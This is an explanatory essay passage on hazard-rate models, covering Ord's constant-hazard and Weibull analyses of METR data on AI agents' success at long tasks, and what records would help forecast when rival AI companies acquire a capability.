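Ord's *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (May 2025) used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning. Ord found that a constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failure per minute, fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, which needs two parameters instead of one. Under a constant hazard, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord considered this model the natural starting point because any other would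 assume a systematic change in the hazard that the data did not yet justify.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted a new analysis that fitted a Weibull distribution to the data. The exponential is a special case of the Weibull, so a Weibull always fits at least as well, and a better fit alone would not have settled the matter. Ord was persuaded because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every AI model. It was around 0.6 for most of them and 0.37 for humans.

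The choice of distribution matters most for very short and very long tasks. Under a constant hazard, an agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks should succeed at 6% of four-hour tasks and 99% of 52-second tasks. Under a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 0.6, the same agent should succeed at 20% of four-hour tasks, but it reaches 99% only for tasks of about three seconds.

Models that fit the data about equally well can disagree widely at the extremes. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a task length for 99% success that is 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before seeing the data, but concludes that nobody knows which is right. Long-run forecasts of when rivals will acquire a capability have the same problem, with far less data.

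The falling hazard has two possible explanations, as it does for software flaws. Agents may become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Or each task may have a constant hazard that is higher for some tasks than for others, so that the hazard falls only when tasks are pooled. Ord had already warned of the second possibility in 2025.

### Data that would distinguish the shapes

The most useful record would list every rival known to be trying, successful or not, with the date it began, the date of any success and the channel it used. If the mean wait were known and the true process had three equal steps, about a dozen completed waits would on average be enough to favour three steps over a constant hazard by 20 to 1. If the hazard were in fact constant, half as many would be enough to favour it by the same ratio. In practice the mean is unknown and many waits are censored, so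 an analyst would need more.

A few very short or very long waits can reveal more about the distribution than many waits of middling length. The chance that at least one of five independent rivals is still waiting after five years is 4% if each has a known rate of 0.95 per year, and 84% if each is equally likely to have a rate of 1.8 or 0.1. Seeing even one rival still trying after five years is strong evidence against the assumption that all five have the known rate. Successes within the first few weeks are evidence against a long build time, provided the start date is right.

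An analyst needs repeated observations of the same rival to tell whether each rival's hazard falls over time or only the group's does. Ord makes this point about physical objects, and Proschan could make this distinction because each aircraft failed many times. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek have each released several models, so an analyst could compare how long each company took to match successive closed models. This would work only if each company's rate stayed roughly the same, which is doubtful when their budgets, chips and staff change every year.

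An analyst can also estimate a falling hazard without choosing a distribution. Barlow and colleagues divide the record at each failure and calculate the failure rate for each interval. Wherever the rate rises between neighboring intervals, they merge them. In their example with ten items, the first three intervals merge into one with a rate of 0.030 per unit of time, and the next three have rates of about 0.020, 0.019 and 0.018. After the last failure, the method gives either no estimate or an estimate of zero, depending on how the test ended. An analyst studying rivals could therefore use the method to describe the years on record, but not to forecast later ones.

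Recording how each rival obtained the capability would help with several of these problems. Theft, development and publication probably have differently shaped hazards, and pooling them can hide the shape of each. Commey suggests modeling each with its own hazard. The record should also show when several rivals acquired a capability from the same source, so that an analyst counts one publication of weights as one event rather than a hundred independent successes.
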